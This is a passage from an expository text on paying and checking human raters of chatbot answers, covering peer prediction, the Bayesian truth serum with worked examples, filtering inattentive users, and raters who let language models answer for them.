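These guarantees assume that raters have nothing to coordinate on except their honest impressions. Suppose half the answers are longer than a page, and every rater reports "like" for exactly those. Raters then always match on the same question and match half the time on different ones, so their average score is 0.5, compared with only 0.08 for honest raters. The rule rewards any shared reaction to the question, and raters can agree on length more easily than on quality.

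### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) also avoids the need for the employer to know the probabilities. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

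Suppose people are asked whether they prefer short or long answers from a chatbot. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 60 per cent or 20 per cent of people prefer short ones. Someone who prefers short answers takes their own taste as evidence for the higher figure, raises its probability to 0.75 and predicts a share of 50 per cent. Someone who prefers long answers predicts 33 per cent. If everyone is honest, the scores are:

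| Actual share preferring short answers | Score for "short" | Score for "long" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A person who prefers short answers expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.11 for saying "short" and −0.19 for saying "long". A person who prefers long answers expects 0.05 for saying "long" and −0.28 for saying "short". Honesty earns more even for people who think they are in the minority, because each person expects their own taste to be more common than the others predict.

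The method assumes that people start from the same beliefs and that the group is large enough that one person's answer doesn't affect the shares. It also relies on other people answering honestly. If everyone said "short" and predicted that everyone would, all the scores would be zero. Honest people average 0.07 on their answers and −0.07 on their predictions, so their total also averages zero if the two scores count equally.

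*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and people paid by their scores were more truthful. The invented items made it possible to check people's answers, but nobody can check whether a rater really prefers short answers.

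### Unpaid users

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know better than a hired rater what they wanted from their questions, but the company can't plant test questions among theirs, and it can hardly ask them to judge the same answers twice.

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose that the two answers a user compares should come from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answers 74 per cent of the time, a user who chooses them 62 per cent of the time is probably paying attention to about half the comparisons and choosing at random on the rest, since 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62. The company can then discard the choices of the least attentive users.

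A user's choices alone don't show how attentive they are. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60 per cent of the time might be fully attentive and prefer it only that often, or might always prefer it but pay attention to only one comparison in five and choose at random otherwise. Cai and Li assume that the stronger model's advantage is the same for every user, and that the company has measured it separately using a few dozen comparisons by experts. If the advantage varies between users, an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style will look careless, and the company will discard a real preference.

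They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Keeping only the 80 per cent who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points in four tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users then chose each side equally often. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, so the tests don't show how well the method works with real people.

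### Raters who use a language model

Careless raters can now have a language model answer for them instead of guessing. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of this among 250 Americans who answered a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. The share of respondents who appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most of the earlier estimates they cite fall between 20 and 45 per cent, but the tasks and methods differed.

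Copying and pasting was the most useful sign that a rater had used a language model. Xu and Malkin also recorded keystrokes and browser tab switches, but they could not confirm who had used one. Other researchers often rely on impressions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that, of 44 researchers who had noticed such use in their own studies, 64 per cent cited a machine-like writing style and only 11 per cent had used automated detectors, which are unreliable. Some of the use may be harmless. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) mentions participants who only want to translate the instructions or improve their prose.

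Raters who choose between two answers are harder to check than raters who write their own, because they produce no text whose style can be examined and don't need to paste anything. An employer might still notice that a rater copied the question or kept switching tabs.

Asking people not to use language models can help. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no sign of language model use among the 50 people they had asked. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced data quality. They also gave the survey to AI agents that can operate a web browser. These agents often disclosed that they were AI and declined to continue, which is useful only as long as agents keep disclosing it.

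Paying for performance may encourage more raters to use language models. A model can pass most test questions, especially if another model selected them, and can answer repeated questions consistently. Two raters who use the same model will also tend to agree, so peer prediction may pay them more than honest raters who disagree.

Raters who let a language model answer for them can distort the results more than raters who toss coins. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer short answers. If 30 per cent of raters toss coins, short answers win 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57 per cent of comparisons. If those raters instead use a language model that always picks long answers, short answers win only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent. The developer would then wrongly conclude that most people prefer long answers and train its chatbot to write them.
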